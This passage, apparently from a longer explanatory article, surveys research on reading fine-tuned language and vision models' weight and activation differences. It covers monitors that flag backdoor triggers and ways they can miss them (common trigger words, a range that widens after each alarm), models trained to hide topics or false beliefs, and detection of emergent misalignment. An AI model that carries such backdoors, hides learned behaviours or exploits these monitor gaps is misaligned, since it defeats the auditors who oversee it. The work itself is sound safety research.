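They studied the attention heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines what information the head reads from an image and what it passes on. Singular value decomposition splits each head's product into 64 pairs of input and output directions, which gives 4,096 pairs across the 64 heads.

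The closest single word can be a poor name for a direction. A direction for red apples might get the label "apple" or "red", and either would miss half of the meaning. The researchers therefore describe each output direction as a sum of several concepts, chosen one at a time from a large dictionary. If r is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain, the next choice is the concept c with the highest value of

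r·c + λ × (average similarity between c and the concepts already chosen).

With λ = 0, the concepts reproduce the direction well but are often largely unrelated. A higher λ favours sets of concepts that make sense together.

An editing experiment suggests that the names reflect what the directions encode. Gentile and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, without fine-tuning it, on birds pictured against backgrounds that don't match their habitats. Deleting the directions whose names described backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

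They then fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds and named the directions of the weight difference. The top directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" after tuning on flowers, "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" after pets, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" after birds. A language model judged most of the directions relevant to the fine-tuning subject, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The singular directions of the whole matrices hardly changed, so naming those would mostly have described the base model.

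The judge knew which subject to look for, so its verdicts would mean more if compared with the share of directions it calls relevant to flowers in a model tuned on birds. The names also describe subjects rather than behaviour. "English bulldog" doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at recognising bulldogs, and a tendency to flatter users would be much harder to name this way.

### Monitoring a model along its changed directions

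The directions of a weight difference can be useful even if no one has labeled them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used them to detect when a language model does something it learned in fine-tuning. In each layer, they took the top 20 output directions of the weight difference for both the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection matrix. As the model processed ordinary conversations, they recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The method flags a new prompt if the similarity at any token falls outside a recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

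This requires no examples of the behaviour. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a secret phrase, that phrase should push the model's activations unusually far along some of the changed directions.

The method's false alarm rate also has an upper bound. Among n ordinary prompts in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The real rate is probably lower, because one unusual prompt is likely to set new highs or lows on several directions at once.

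Zhong and Raghunathan mainly tested the monitor on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and at most 0.7% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 66.7% of triggered conversations, a result that the paper's headline range of 93 to 100% leaves out. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor's normal range had probably already widened to include them. The monitor did much better in a rerun with different trigger words, but an attacker could choose common ones. Each alarm also widens the range, so the monitor may miss a trigger the second time it appears.

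The choice of directions seems to matter. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 98.7 to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler method, which measured only the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations, caught 11.5 to 97.4%.

The monitor was less consistent on models trained to forget something. It flagged 91.0% of the relevant conversations for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36.2% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

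Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three public chat models with no planted behaviour. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts that suited emojis. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but it didn't reveal that OLMo used emojis far more than Llama.

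OLMo's training data is public, so it is possible to check what the audit missed. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the fine-tuning data, but none of the roughly 1,000 descriptions mentioned politics. Maths made up 4.8 to 7.7% and appeared in 15 descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change behaviour much, and OLMo was indeed poor at maths. Even so, the lack of a matching direction doesn't show that a subject was absent from the training data. The audit also depends on the conversations used, and it can't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

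### Classifiers trained on weights

If many fine-tuned models with known training data are available, a classifier can learn to recognise the training data from the weights. Shin and colleagues, who found that subtracting the base model often makes such classifiers more accurate, multiply one layer's weight difference by 128 learned vectors:

Φ = ΔW U,

where U holds the vectors as columns. A small network then predicts from Φ, and from similar measurements, which classes of image the model trained on.

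Subtracting the same base from every model adds no information, so it can only help by making the pattern easier to learn. Shin and colleagues tested whether subtracting something else would work as well. For ResNets, subtracting a random matrix of the same size gave 91.2% accuracy, no real improvement on the raw weights. Subtracting the average of the fine-tuned models gave 95.4%, close to the 96.8% with the true base. The average contains the base plus whatever change the models share, so it can replace the base model when that is unavailable.

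This approach requires knowing which models share a base. The researchers pooled 2,988 image models from three families with the same architecture, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted them perfectly by family using the weights of one layer. But grouping mistakes reduce accuracy, which fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when models from other families replaced 5% of a family's training set.

The larger limitation is that a classifier can detect only the traits it was trained to recognise, so these classifiers would miss any trait that nobody had thought to label. They needed about 700 labelled models per family to learn to recognise image classes. Shin and colleagues tested only image models.

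The weights may also hold information about the rest of a training run. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* reports that a model's final weights can be predicted from a partly fine-tuned version in some cases. This is consistent with what Ilharco's group found, that the direction of a task vector settles early.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe their own fine-tuning in words, rather than choose from a fixed list of answers as classifiers do. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of models fine-tuned from one base model, each on a known topic. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these models, makes it correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

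If a is the adapter's change to the weights and τ_i is the task vector of model i, training minimises the average of

−log p(y_i | q; θ_base + τ_i + a),

where q is the question and y_i the correct answer. The order of addition doesn't matter, so θ_base + a can be seen as an interpreter that takes a task vector as its input. The vector goes directly into the interpreter's own weights, with no need to translate it into text or activations first.

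For the main test, the researchers trained each model to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. One model compared language models to basketball stars when given the right code and otherwise answered normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored each of the adapter's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For comparison, the researchers had another language model guess the topic from the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, with or without the code.

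| Model | 20 questions, no code | 20 questions with the code | Adapter, no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

In the three larger models, the adapter did about as well without the code as the questioner did with it. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring at least 4.58 on Qwen3-4B. A smaller training set of 1,165 models was enough for a score of 4.73 on Qwen3-4B. Each model costs about 1.6 cents in computing time to make.

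Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover a news headline from models tuned on 100 stories about the same event. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. This is less impressive than the hidden-topic result, because asking the tuned model for a news story and summarising that story scored 3.65 and 4.11 on the same two models.

The adapters failed almost completely on types of change they had not learned to describe. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. These scores are close to what the same models scored with no adapter.

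Scores also varied among test models that had undergone full fine-tuning instead of rank-one LoRA, averaging 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. The judge gave 43% of the Qwen answers the lowest score and 31% the highest, so an auditor would often get either the right topic or a completely wrong one.

Adapters trained to report the trigger, a secret code, instead of the topic got none of the 100 test codes right for any of the five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the topic is easier because the model only has to produce a version of the hidden behaviour, whereas to name the code it would have to work backwards from the mechanism that recognises it. They compare this to finding a password from a program that can only check whether a guess is correct.

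If they are right, the adapter may be eliciting the hidden behaviour more than reading the weights. They leave open whether it mainly interprets the weights or the activations those weights produce. An auditor could use the adapter to reveal a hidden interest in basketball, but not to find what triggers it. The monitor can flag a trigger when someone uses it, but it doesn't describe what the model has learned.

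Later work suggests that more varied training helps. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained one adapter on six categories of behaviour and tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden concerning behaviours. These models differed from those in the training set in both their behaviours and how they had learned them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct description of their hidden behaviour. This is a lenient test, since a model could pass while giving mostly wrong answers, but an auditor who can check each answer might need only one correct one. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tries to explain the task vector, and aims to go beyond deliberately planted behaviours.

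### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, starts with a known trait and looks for the matching direction in weight space. Its developers fine-tuned a model twice from the same starting point, once on answers that showed a trait and once on answers that showed its opposite. They then subtracted one set of weights from the other:

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋.

Adding λw to a model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting λw should weaken it. The developers produced the training answers by instructing the model to show the trait or its opposite, then removed the instruction before training. The model therefore had to learn the trait itself rather than how to follow the instruction.

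Subtracting the opposite model removes changes unrelated to the trait. Suppose τ₊ = (0.3, 0.2) and τ₋ = (−0.1, 0.2), where the second weight reflects the format that both sets of answers share. The contrastive vector is w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (0.4, 0), which leaves the format out. Subtracting τ₊ alone, as in the toxicity experiment by Ilharco's group, would change both weights. Subtracting the average of the fine-tuned models helped the weight classifiers for a similar reason.

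The developers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they used questions that were less like the training questions than the ones in earlier work. Weight steering did better on these, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. When they steered models towards "evil" answers, activation steering more often produced reasoning that didn't match the final choice.

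In a third experiment, the developers trained a model on school maths problems without any refusals, then tested it on harmful requests written in the style of maths problems. They built the steering vector from a narrow set of openly harmful requests. Adding it to the weights made the model refuse the disguised requests too, while activation steering based on the same data didn't work. Mixing refusals into the maths training also worked surprisingly well, so the main advantage of weight steering here may be that developers can apply it after training.

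The greater flexibility of weight changes could explain these results. Activation steering typically adds the same vector whatever the input, so it pushes harmless and harmful requests in the same direction. A weight change adds ΔW·x to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input, so it can have a large effect on harmful requests and a small one on ordinary maths.

The evidence on side effects is limited because the developers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to longer tasks such as writing or programming. They also compared weight steering with only one activation steering method, and a better one might perform as well as weight steering.

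### Detecting emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. For example, a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Ordinary testing can miss this because the tester has to think of the questions that would reveal it.

A contrastive vector can be used to test a model for misalignment without asking it questions or having examples of it misbehaving. The weight steering researchers built an "evil" vector w and measured its cosine similarity with the task vector of each suspect model. With a few exceptions, the similarity separated models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment from models trained on control data.

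The contrast matters here too. In the two-weight example, a harmless model that learned only the shared format might have the task vector (0, 0.2). Its cosine with τ₊ is 0.55, which looks suspicious, but its cosine with w is zero.

The developers describe this kind of monitoring as crude. A single similarity score doesn't show what a model will do wrong, and it may be unreliable. An "evil" vector built from obviously evil answers may miss subtler forms of misalignment. The test would also not catch a model whose bad behaviour comes from its reasoning during use, with no matching trait in its weights.

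Emergent misalignment can be found in a model's activations as well as its weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's can cause broad misalignment when researchers add it to a model as a steering vector.

### Comparing activations and output scores

Researchers can also compare what two models do with the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had base and fine-tuned models read 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations,

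δ = h_ft − h_base.

They translated δ into words by inserting it into the model and recording which tokens became likely. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with instructions for making a cake.

The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation results. Details were harder to recover, and the answers received a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

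Minder and colleagues argue that baking shows up in a model's response to random web pages because, when every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the base model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, so the constant bias had been helping there, but two got better at predicting ordinary text, where it had been hurting them.

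*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. At each of 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks the tokens by how often they appear in these lists. For one test model, which had picked up a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, the top-ranked tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "kitty".

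A harder test used a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Kocher and colleagues found tokens, including "Kotlin" and "chocolate", related to at least a third of the beliefs.

These tokens are only clues, because the researchers interpreted them by matching them against an existing list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" wouldn't know about the model's belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Some matches are also loose, such as the one between "math" and a belief that answers should reassure users that maths can be difficult.

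The results also depend on the choice of text. English web text gave little sign of a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but multilingual text brought many colour words to the top of the list. Comparing weights directly avoids this dependence, although Zhong and Raghunathan reintroduced it in their audits by using conversations to interpret the directions.

### Whether narrow test models make detection look too easy

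Minder and colleagues see their high success rate partly as a warning about the test models. When they fine-tuned new models on false facts mixed with unrelated web text, adding one unrelated document for every ten documents containing the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. Weaker learning could explain some of the drop, particularly in a small Llama model that learned the false facts less well, but this was much less of a problem in the other models. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

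The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical chat model. When unrelated text is added to the training data, favoring one subject all the time no longer helps the model, because it raises the loss on the other documents. The model has to learn when the subject is relevant, so random web pages reveal much less about the fine-tuning.

Comparing logits held up better, giving Kocher and colleagues more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents per fine-tuning document. But this comparison covered only one family of small models trained on the baking facts, and it used a version of the activation method that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their main one. Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a case closer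 to ordinary post-training. The top tokens were words such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These show a change in style but not which problems the model had learned to solve.

Weight-based methods should be less vulnerable to this problem. A model that has learned when to bring up a subject still stores that knowledge in its weights, even if it shows no sign of it on unrelated text. The hidden-topic models answer normally without the code, yet the adapter still identified their topics. The backdoored models also show their behaviour only when the trigger appears.

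But these models are narrow in another sense, since each hidden-topic model learned only one topic, through a rank-one change to each matrix. Many LoRA backdoors are similarly easy for the monitor to detect, because 20 directions fully cover any weight difference of rank 20 or less. Low rank can't explain all of the monitor's success, because the monitor also flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in fully fine-tuned models. But those models still had a distinct, planted behaviour.

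Of these weight-based tests, the audit of OLMo comes closest to the problem an outside auditor would face, because OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of data for ordinary use. The audit found three directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, but none related to politics, which made up a much larger share.
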